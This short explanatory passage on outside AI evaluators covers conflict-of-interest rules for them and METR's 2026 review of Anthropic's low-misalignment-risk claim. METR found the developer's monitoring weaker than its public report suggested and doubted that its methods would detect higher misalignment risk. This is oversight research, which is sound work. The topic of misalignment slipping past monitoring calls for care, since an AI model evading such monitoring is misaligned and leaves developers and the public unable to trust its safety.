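Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) endorses a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. It also cites the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from providing certain other services that could compromise their audits.

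Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a developer's public report doesn't reveal. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
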